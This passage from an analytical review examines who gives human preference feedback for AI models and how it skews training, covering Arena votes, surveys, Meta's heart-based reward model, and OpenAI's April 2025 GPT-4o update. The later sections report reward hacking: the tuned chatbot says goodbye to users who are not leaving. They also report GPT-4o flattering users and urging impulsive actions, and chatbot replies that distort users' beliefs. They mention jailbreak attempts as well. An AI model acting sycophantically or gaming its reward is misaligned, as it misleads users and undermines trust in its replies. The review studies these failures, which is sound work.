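Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. This was a guess, but it fits the fact that voting jumped when the site added new models or updated its leaderboard. The team also checked the quality of the votes by having Berkeley graduate students judge samples of the same answers. The students looked up the facts and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time.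 Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters missing factual errors. The comparison helps in assessing quick votes, but it is weak evidence about whether the voters' tastes are typical, because Berkeley graduate students don't represent the public well.

In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that about 30% of the prompts in a more recent set of 135,634 votes, from April to July 2025, were on developer and AI topics. They had a language model summarise each prompt's topic, grouped the summaries into 400 clusters, and used a stronger model to sort the clusters into broader categories, which they corrected by hand.

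Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that software developers and AI practitioners are overrepresented. They are probably right, but people who can't program have good reason to ask a chatbot for code, and programmers also ask for recipes. The 30% is firm evidence about which comparisons the data contain but weaker evidence about who made them. This is fairly good news for model developers, because the topic of each vote is recorded, though the voter's occupation is not, so they can rebalance the votes by topic.

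Some visitors were plainly trying out the site. "How many 'r's are there in strawberry?", a well-known trick question for language models, appeared 205 times with minor variations, and more than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting. Answers to a greeting barely differ, yet voters picked a winner 79% of the time, compared with 72.5% across the whole dataset. A broader group of voters might well do the same, since the site invites people to pick a winner.

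3D Arena, a similar site for computer-generated 3D objects, has published better figures on how its votes divide among its users. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) reports 123,243 votes from 8,096 people. The median voter cast 8 votes, and only 3.7% cast more than 50. Ebert argues that this reflects broad engagement rather than the work of a few "super voters", and that it supports the statistical validity of the results.

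According to the published figures, the top 3.7% of voters, about 300 people, could have cast anywhere from an eighth to almost two-thirds of all the votes. If every voter had instead cast 15 votes, no single person's quirks could distort the ranking. But the voters would still be people who have an account with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and who enjoy comparing 3D objects. If such people like bright colours more than most, a ranking based on 8,096 of them will be very stable but give too much weight to bright colours.

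Ebert's check for fraud can't detect this either. It compares each person's votes with the community's consensus and flags anyone who departs too far from it; it flagged 31 accounts. This is a sensible way to find bots, but it treats the majority as correct by design, so it could also flag a sincere voter with rare tastes.

It is hard to tell from the site's results whether its voters were unusual or just hasty. Professionals who work with 3D objects generally want a clean mesh, a surface of neatly arranged polygons that is easier to animate and edit. Voters tended to prefer Gaussian splats, which build an object out of soft coloured blobs and tend to look brighter. When the same generator produced both, the splat version's rating was 78 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 61% of direct comparisons. Ebert attributes this to fast judgments that favour immediate visual appeal.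 That may be right, but it is also possible that few voters were professionals and the rest had no use for a clean mesh. The records don't include voters' occupations, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

### From membership to taste

None of these records shows that volunteers' tastes differ from other people's. A pool that is 89% male can still have the same preferences as the public, and matching the census doesn't guarantee that a pool will.

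However much Pick-a-Pic's users agree with one another, their choices can't show whether people with different tastes never opened the app. *PAL* found so much agreement in the dataset that it created disagreement artificially to test its method, adding filters to the images and dividing the users into two groups. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same dataset to study how tastes differ, with a separate reward for each of the 631 heaviest users.

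Raters' choices reveal more about their tastes. *What's in My Human Feedback?* describes an automated method for finding the features that predict which output wins, and applies it to seven datasets. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, while annotators in two datasets of chatbot conversations disfavoured them. Arena's voters tended to vote against refusals. These differences may not come from the raters, since Reddit's voters were judging other people's replies on a forum, where a joke may be more welcome than it is from a chatbot. To attribute the difference to the raters, researchers would need differently recruited people to judge the same generators, as the HUMAINE project did with chatbots.

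## Comparisons with broader samples

Surveys of the public give an idea of which groups a pool of users will miss. To find out whether different groups also have different preferences, researchers in two large projects paid a wider range of people to judge chatbots.

### Users and non-users

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults said in February 2026 that they ever used a chatbot. The survey covered 5,119 members of a standing panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by post. A chart from the same survey, *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (Pew Research Center, 2026), breaks down daily use by age.

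| Group | Ever use a chatbot | Use one daily |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 49% | 24% |
| Men | 50% | 27% |
| Women | 47% | 20% |
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 31% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 34% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 19% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 7% |

In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. That gap has closed, although men still use chatbots more often. The age gap remains wide, especially among daily users, who have the most chances to give feedback. People in their thirties and forties are about five times as likely as those over 65 to use a chatbot every day.

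Use also rises with income and education. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports Census Bureau data from June 2025 on whether anyone in a household had used AI in the past two months. The share reporting use was 29.6% among people who had not finished high school, 46.1% among those with a high school diploma and 55.8% among those with some college education.

Comparisons between countries are harder because the results depend so much on the survey. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults surveyed in May 2026 said they had used a language model in the past week. That is well above the share who told Pew three months earlier that they ever used a chatbot. *Three fifths of Germans using AI tools at least occasionally* (2026) reports that 59% of Germans use AI tools at least occasionally. The two American surveys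 differ too much to show whether Germans use AI more or less than Americans do.

A minority of people generate images with AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of American adults use chatbots to create or edit images or videos, though this excludes specialist apps such as Midjourney.

A company that only wants to please its current users can reasonably ignore everyone else, but its preference data can become outdated as the user base changes. Among the non-users in Pew's survey, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 40% said they were not at all likely to start within a year. However, Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use among people over 65 rose from 4% in 2023 to 19% in 2026, though the question changed slightly. Preference data from 2023 therefore contains few choices by a group that is now a noticeable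 part of the audience.

### Which chatbots different groups prefer

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a project that paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots. The researchers recruited similar numbers from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots, side by side, for at least three turns, then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower qualities such as communication style.

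To turn these choices into scores, Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Each chatbot has a general score, θ, shared by all participants. It also has an adjustment, u, which is the sum of separate adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics, divided by √3 to keep it on the same scale as a single adjustment. A larger ν makes ties more common. The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates how much groups differ in general and uses this to pull the adjustments of groups with little data toward zero. For the overall ranking, the team averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in the census, a form of post-stratification.

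Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 chatbots. To measure disagreement, Petrova and colleagues counted how many places a chatbot's rank within a group differed from its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Among Americans, Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first with those aged 18 to 34 and fifth with those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second with the younger group and tenth with the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with the 55-and-over group in both countries.

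Ranks can exaggerate small differences. Many of the lower-placed chatbots had scores too close to separate, so some would have changed places by chance even if every group had the same tastes. But the groups were of similar size, so chance should have affected the age, political and ethnic rankings about equally, and it probably doesn't explain why age stands out.

The age effect may still reflect what people asked about rather than a difference in taste. Participants chose their own topics, and if older people asked more about health, for example, they may have favoured whichever chatbot handles health questions best. Older participants also declared more ties (12.5%) than the youngest (9.7%). Petrova and colleagues call this a 29% rise in indecisiveness, which is correct but makes a difference of under 3 percentage points sound large.

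A rough calculation shows how much an age skew could matter. Suppose half the public is under 50 and half is over. According to Pew's figures, about 33% of the younger half and 13% of the older half use a chatbot daily. If all daily users were equally likely to vote, 72% of the voters would be under 50. If 60% of younger people and 40% of older people preferred answer A, the public would be evenly split, but A would get 54% of the votes. This four-point error is modest given how strongly both use and taste depend on age in the example. A developer who knew the voters' ages could correct it, but differences in taste between voters and non-voters of the same age are harder to correct.

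HUMAINE can't rule those out, because it adjusted only for age, ethnicity and politics. It did not adjust for sex or for education, and AI use differs greatly by education. The formula also assumes that the effects of the three traits simply add together. When Petrova and colleagues checked this on the tie rates, combinations of traits accounted for between 7% and 50% of the variation, depending on the country and the pair of traits. Some of the British combinations had as few as 26 observations.

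All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies paid participants for research. Their paper criticises comparison sites for relying on self-selected visitors. Prolific sells an alternative, so it benefits if developers conclude they need broader samples. The data are public, so others can check the analysis.

A more serious limitation is that Prolific's panel is itself opt-in. Its members signed up to take online studies for money, and many seem to be keen users of AI. Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci (2025), in *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning*, surveyed 776 people through Prolific in February 2025, and 88% used language models for everyday learning. At about the same time, Pew found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The questions differed, and a survey about AI may attract people who use it, but the gap is very large. HUMAINE's older participants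 are probably much more comfortable with chatbots than most people their age. HUMAINE is good evidence that preferences differ between groups within an online panel, but it may understate how much the panel differs from everyone else.

### Who gains from the choice of raters

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses on age, sex and ethnicity. In late 2023, 77% of these participants had already used a language model directly, while fewer than a quarter of American adults had tried ChatGPT.

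Kirk and colleagues asked participants for two conversations about anything, two about the participant's values and two about something controversial. Participants talked to 21 language models. For each opening message, they received up to four answers and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100.

Kirk and colleagues then ran a simulation in which a small panel picks one model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the American sample, as well as panels of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Each panel chose the model with its highest average rating. They measured how well that choice suited the whole American sample and, separately, people who were not male, people who were not white and people under 45. The two measures were the average rating a group gave the model and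 how often its members picked the model as their favourite when they saw it.

Smaller panels were more likely to pick a worse model because ten people's ratings are noisy. Panels of 100 men also made worse choices for the population than mixed panels of 100. An all-male panel was never more likely than a mixed one to pick a model that reached any given level of satisfaction.

All-white panels did slightly better for the population as a whole than mixed panels of the same size, but left non-white people worse off. The overall gain probably arises because most of the sample is white, so an all-white panel identifies the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would conclude that the all-white panel was better.

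More representative raters can make the choice of a single model fairer, but whichever model a panel chose, most people would have preferred another. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared, compared with about 25% if people had picked at random among four answers.

Kirk and colleagues note that their samples are small and that groups may have differed in what they talked about as well as in what they liked. Topics don't explain all the disagreement, since people who asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, still rated the answers differently. The simulation also chose between finished models rather than training one. Real preference datasets usually have far more than 100 raters, so the result about noisy small panels matters less for them than the results about men and white people, which wouldn't change with more raters of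 the same kind.

### When the same voters change their minds

The same pool of raters can produce different data from one year to the next. Li and Hitt attribute changes in product ratings over time to later buyers wanting different things from early ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether individual raters change too.

Chen and colleagues used Arena's public records from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters could choose one of the two answers, a tie, or "both are bad". The researchers kept the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so that model updates could not explain changes in how voters judged a pair. They then tracked the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs over time.

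| Comparison | Rise in "both are bad" votes |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 points a month |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 points a month |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 points a month |
| New voters' first recorded votes on the same pair | 1.25 points per month of later arrival |

On average, 17.1% of these votes were "both are bad", so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. The rise also appears without a statistical model, since the share rose in all 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

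The two rows that follow the same voter show that individuals' verdicts became harsher at least as fast as verdicts overall, so the trend can be explained without harsher people replacing more lenient ones. The test is imperfect because the records identify voters by network address, which several people can share, and because it covers only people who came back to vote again.

The result for newcomers is more ambiguous. Users who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote, perhaps because they had already used better chatbots elsewhere or because they were different kinds of people to begin with.

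Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. It was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, and it persisted when Chen and colleagues adjusted for prompt language, difficulty and changes to the site's design. But the records contain no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. Nor could they tell whether voters had raised their standards or become better at noticing mistakes.

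Voters' choices *between* answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. Pairwise preference data are therefore less vulnerable to changing standards than thumbs-down clicks and other verdicts on a single output. A developer who pools those verdicts across years will mix different standards, and an unchanged chatbot will probably appear to get worse.

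Recruiting a broader pool wouldn't necessarily keep users' standards from rising. Chen and colleagues leave open whether the general public's standards have risen as fast as those of self-selected users. They suggest keeping some unchanged models in circulation as a reference. Of 18 unchanged models with enough votes, 17 appeared to get worse. When the team subtracted the monthly changes measured on other models' pairs, the average rise in "both are bad" votes fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

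### Careless votes

Inattentive voters can also produce an odd ranking. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models with random ones. When 10% of the votes were random, two of the three models they followed moved five places. Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th and Mistral-7b-instruct fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b-chat stayed at 21st.

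This is a useful warning against reading too much into a few places on a leaderboard, but the movements look like noise. Llama-2-13b-chat had *fallen* by two places when 5% of the votes were random. Together, the three models appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so relatively few votes determined their ranks. The 10% rate of random votes is also an assumption, because Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real voters are careless.

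Random votes pull win rates toward 50%, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. If a share r of voters click at random, an output that would otherwise win a share p of the votes wins (1 − r)p + r/2, leaving ties aside. With 10% random votes, a 73% win rate becomes 70.7%, and the Bradley–Terry gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.88. The preferred output still leads, so random clicking can't explain a consistent taste such as 3D Arena voters' preference for Gaussian splats.

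Careless voting doesn't explain the rise in "both are bad" votes either. If it had become more common in 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes should have drifted toward 50%, but it didn't. That share did fall during 2023, when there were far fewer votes, so carelessness may have contributed then.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed the same outputs to volunteers and to a representative sample. Kirk and colleagues came closest by applying the same ranking method to Arena's votes and to their own dataset, PRISM. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse with PRISM's participants than with Arena's voters, and some small open models, such as Zephyr 7B, did significantly better. But PRISM's participants mostly discussed values and controversies, while many of Arena's voters asked for help with coding and other practical tasks. PRISM also told its models to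 keep answers to 50 words or fewer. Either difference could have changed the ranking even if the two groups had identical tastes.

Comparing HUMAINE with Arena has similar problems. HUMAINE required at least three turns of conversation, while about 86% of the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied followed a single turn. Only 2.4% of HUMAINE's conversations were requests for technical assistance, whereas developer and AI topics are common on Arena. There is even less evidence for images, because HUMAINE and PRISM covered only text.

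The missing experiment would show the same prompts and outputs to volunteers and to a representative sample. The volunteers would come from an image app or a comparison site, and the representative sample from randomly chosen addresses, with tablets for people without internet access. Everyone would have to judge prompts that someone else had written, since otherwise only the volunteers would know what the writer wanted. With 1,000 people from each group judging a pair, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 4 points, which is small enough to detect the 8-point skew in the earlier example of glossy pictures.

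Researchers could ask half of the volunteers and half of the representative sample to choose at a glance, and everyone else to spend several minutes on each pair. If the volunteers' preference for glossy outputs disappeared when they took more time, hasty judgment would explain it. If the preference remained and the representative sample didn't share it, the cause would be self-selection.

Recruitment would be the hardest part. Even Pew's panel has a cumulative response rate of only 3%, counting everyone who declined an invitation or later dropped out. The researchers would need to spend much of their effort persuading reluctant people to take part, since those people may also be the least likely to press a feedback button.

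## Feedback buttons in deployed chatbots

Even regular users of a chatbot rarely press its feedback buttons. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, sampled 372 Google programmers who had each sent more than ten requests to the company's internal coding assistant. Over nine weeks, they had about 6,300 conversations with it, totalling about 36,000 turns. Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the programmers gave feedback on only about 200 turns (0.6%), in 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute this to people having little reason to interrupt their work.

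The rate was lower still on Meta AI, Meta's consumer chatbot, where users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of replies received one. At that rate, by Meng's formula, even a tiny correlation between sending hearts and liking a style would make hearts a poor guide to how many users like that style.

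Design probably explains some of the difference between the two products. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback tools in 32 AI products and reported that many were hard to find or used unclear terms. A heart that appears only after a long press will probably get less use than a visible button, and only from people who know it is there.

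### Training a chatbot on hearts

Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, argue that users are a better guide than the expert annotators who usually supply preference data. Annotators follow written guidelines, so a chatbot tuned on their choices learns preferences that researchers defined. Users are the people the product is for, and they have their own goals and values, which annotators may not share. Han and colleagues treat a heart reaction as a practical substitute for an exact measure of satisfaction.

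The researchers chose hearts because they were numerous in absolute terms, clearly positive, and related to whether people kept using the chatbot. Among new users, a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of first-day replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of being active one to two weeks later. The same increase for thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs-down, with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on their first day, but it can't show that earning more hearts makes users stay, because people who already like a chatbot are more likely both to send hearts and to come back.

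The team then trained a reward model, called P[Love], to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Its training data contained a million replies, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The team raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%, about 100 times their natural share, to give the model enough positive examples. It treated every other reply as a negative example, including any that the user liked but didn't react to. The paper doesn't report how many people sent the 100,000 hearts, so a small group of enthusiasts may have sent many of them.

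On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. However, the replies being compared came from different conversations, and hearts were much more common in companionship (which the paper calls "AI bonding"), recommendations and personal writing than in other kinds of conversation. People also often used them to end a conversation warmly. A reward model could therefore do well on this test partly by identifying the kind of conversation, without being able to pick the better of two replies to the same message.

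Han and colleagues tested a version of this concern on a public dataset of paired replies. They deleted one reply from each pair at random and trained a reward model on the remaining replies, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When choosing between paired replies, the model's accuracy was only 3% lower than a model trained on the full pairs. However, the real task was harder than this test, because hearts depend on the subject of the conversation, whereas random deletion made the labels unrelated to it.

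In the last step, the team tuned a version of Llama 3 70B, one of Meta's language models, using three reward models: P[Love] and two that had learned helpfulness and safety from annotators' judgments. The language model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training reinforced the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every run, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Because the raters and their hearts stayed the same, comparing the runs isolates the effect of optimizing more strongly for hearts.

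Meta then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results of this live test with scores on fixed sets of test prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
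| 0.1 (moderate) | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 (aggressive) | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% increase is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send several hearts.

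Helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts rose. The helpfulness model uses Bradley–Terry scores, so the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 corresponds to the baseline's replies winning roughly 56% of comparisons against it. The moderate version's drop corresponds to about 52%. Safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both versions.

### What the hearts rewarded

Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, although they stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where they were already common. One would expect this if the users who like a warm, bubbly chatbot are also the ones who send hearts.

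In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive a heart, probably because contented users send a heart as they leave. The goodbye didn't cause their satisfaction, but after tuning, the chatbot said goodbye to people who weren't leaving. One high-scoring reply to a greeting began, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you." When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version kept saying goodbye. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

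Han and colleagues call closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. Collecting hearts from more typical users wouldn't fix this if they also send them when leaving a chat. Giving predicted hearts less weight helps, but even the version with a moderate weight used "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, which should allow a goodbye when the user expects one.

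P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised correct refusals because users rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, so the team relied on the safety reward model to counteract the bias.

Han and colleagues' best evidence for trusting users is that P[Love] predicted changes in hearts during live tests. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none tuned directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with those changes. But the test of the tuned versions also counted hearts, so it shows only that training for hearts increases them. Nobody knows whether the 99.9% of replies that got no heart pleased people more, and Han and colleagues leave training for retention to future work. They also kept both reward models based on annotators' judgments, and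 warn that P[Love] alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. Their results support adding users' reactions to annotators' judgments much more strongly than replacing the annotators.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more public failure after adding users' ratings to its training. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its replies aimed to please the user. They flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

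The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought users' ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But OpenAI's account doesn't include a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy that signal caused.

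The small minority of users who press the buttons may not be to blame for the update's flattery. OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. These live tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and usage patterns. If the people who press thumbs are unusually fond of flattery, their ratings would have been as misleading in the test as in training. But usage patterns also include people who never press anything, so if the flattery had put most users off, there should have been at least some sign of it in their usage.

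Short-term approval is therefore a separate cause from self-selection. An ordinary user may enjoy hearing that their plan is brilliant and find out only later that it wasn't. Even a representative panel could make the same mistake if its members voted immediately after reading each reply. The evidence for this is incomplete because OpenAI gives no figures from the test and doesn't say how it chose the users.

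Some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before the launch that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of its launch checks measured sycophancy specifically, and the company decided to trust the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as wrong. This is some evidence against the view that users are a better guide than experts, although user feedback also helped expose the problem within days of the full release.

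OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when live tests look good. It also planned to add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases for users who want to give direct feedback. The alpha phase may reveal complaints sooner, but its users will also be self-selected.

### High ratings for risky conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude to test whether users approve of conversations that could harm them. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions that go against their values. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's suspicion of being under surveillance, declaring a partner "toxic", or writing a breakup message for the user to send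 word for word. An automated classifier graded each conversation's disempowerment potential from none to severe.

The sample contained 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them, with monthly rates between 72.8% and 83.7%. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than this baseline, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

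On Claude, thumbs-up outnumbered thumbs-down by four to one, which is surprising if *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* is right that most people who press the buttons are disappointed. Disappointed users could still be overrepresented among those who gave ratings. If 95% of all replies satisfied the user, for example, the other 5% must have been almost five times as likely to prompt a rating.

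In its summary of the research, Anthropic says that people who give feedback may not be representative of Claude's users, and that the ratings probably overrepresent notably helpful and problematic conversations. The classifier's results allow a rough check. By November 2025, it found mild potential for distorted beliefs in about 5% of rated interactions, compared with about 1.7% of 1.5 million rated and unrated Claude conversations sampled from one week in December 2025.

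Conversations of this kind appear to be about three times as common among rated interactions as in ordinary use, although the factor is approximate and the samples come from different months. Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the two rates directly, because people choose what to rate. But the comparison is useful because a developer needs to know the effect of that choice before training on the ratings.

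The pattern changed when there were signs that harm had happened. Thumbs-up rates fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have adopted value judgments or taken actions that weren't really their own. They stayed above it when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because the users didn't know the beliefs were false. The low ratings for actions are less informative than they look, because the classifier counted an action only if the user expressed regret and connected it to the chatbot's influence, which almost guaranteed low ratings.

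Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that each rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have been rewarding something other than the risky part. They also acknowledge having no record of how the same people would have rated a reply without that part. Differences in subject matter don't seem to explain the result, since the researchers found the same pattern in every domain they examined.

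Timing may explain a little of the association between thumbs-up rates and disempowerment potential. Both rose over the period, so they would be somewhat associated even if users didn't care about the risky behavior. If risky interactions were twice as common from June 2025 onward as before, timing alone would give them a thumbs-up rate of about 80.6%, compared with 79.8% overall. This could account for a gap of about one percentage point, but not a large one.

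Users' approval of these conversations doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used the reward model to select among them. Selecting more strongly for a high score made little difference to the share of disempowering replies, so the scores neither reproduced the preference found in users' raw thumbs ratings nor discouraged such replies.

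### Feedback in the next message

Because so few people press the buttons, researchers also look for feedback in what users type next. A request such as "Could you label the y-axis?" is implicit feedback, since it suggests that the chatbot's last plot had no y-axis label.

Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of the Google programmers' follow-up messages. They found a positive or negative signal in about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the share with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The method had to ignore pasted error messages, which the language model often misclassified as anger. On a sample of turns, its labels matched those of two human readers 75% of the time. The method can't be used on the third of conversations that ended after one user message.

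Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, similarly looked for feedback in follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who shared their logs in exchange for free access to GPT models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% gave no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The Google programmers also sent about seven negative messages for every positive one.

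By contrast, Claude's thumbs ratings are heavily positive. The products and their users differ, but the type of feedback probably matters too. A thumbs-up takes one click, while praising a chatbot in the conversation means writing another message. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. A developer could therefore conclude from thumbs ratings that most users are happy, or from messages that most are annoyed.

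Complaints can still be useful for training. Peng and colleagues sorted WildChat users' reactions into levels of satisfaction, discarded the unclear ones, and trained two reward models on the remaining 186,000. The larger model scored 69.7% on a difficult test of choosing correct answers over ones with a more appealing style, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues think this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. The result is better evidence for learning from users than Meta's hearts provide, although a language model interpreted the reactions and its own judgment may have affected the labels.

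Peng and colleagues also found that, among datasets of the same size, those with ten times as many users produced better reward models. This supports limiting how much data each person contributes, but it doesn't show that the reward model would suit people who never used WildChat, because everyone in the datasets had chosen to use the service.

Refusals caused trouble here too. Users often objected when a chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and a reward model trained on those objections would learn that refusing was a mistake. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for unjustified complaints of this kind, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. They then trained a smaller version of the reward model with and without the corrected cases:

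| Training data | Prefers refusing a sensitive request | Prefers answering a harmless one |
|---|---|---|
| With the corrected cases | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without them | 28.5% | 97.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% in each column, so without the corrected cases the reward model usually gave the higher score to the reply it should have rejected. A few hundred labels probably had such a large effect because the dataset contained few other examples of refusals. The correction also made the reward model considerably worse at identifying harmless requests.

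Refusals are rarely the reason users complain. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and a set of conversations from the site now called Arena. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in both, and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among other replies. This is compatible with Peng and colleagues' result, because objections to refusals can be a very small share of all complaints and still account for most of what a reward model learns about refusing.

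Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. When they read examples, they saw users praising the chatbot for answering inappropriate requests. Many of the praised conversations from Arena were jailbreaking attempts, in which users tried to get the model to break its safety rules and used praise to encourage it. Training on that praise would teach a model to comply with such requests.

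Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints and tried using their content. They gave a stronger language model the user's request, the original reply and the complaint, and asked for a better reply. They also had the model answer the request from scratch. A reward model scored the revised reply higher than the from-scratch one 48% of the time when it was shown the complaint, but 19% of the time when it was shown only the request.

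The complaints probably added wishes missing from the original requests, so a reply that met those wishes looked worse to a judge who didn't know about them. This supports Kirstain and colleagues' argument that users know things about their own requests that outsiders can't see. It also makes the feedback harder to reuse, because what one person wanted may not suit the next person who types the same request. Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints in training improved results on a test of short questions but not on one with longer and more complex requests.

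## What image scoring models learned to reward

Outsiders can rarely test the reward models behind a commercial chatbot, but PickScore and several other image scoring models are public. To audit one, a researcher gives it pictures with known features and checks which pictures score higher. If the researcher edits a hundred photographs to make the people look younger and nearly all the scores go up, the model rewards youth, or at least something that changes with it, such as smoother skin. Finding out why is harder, because the cause may be the raters, the instructions they followed or the pictures they saw.

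### The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets for training AI, released the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor in 2022. The program predicts how people would rate a picture on a scale from 1 to 10, using only the picture and not a prompt. LAION used it to select images from a collection of 5.86 billion, and Stability AI trained the first versions of its generator, Stable Diffusion, on the selection. Researchers also use the predictor to judge generators' output.

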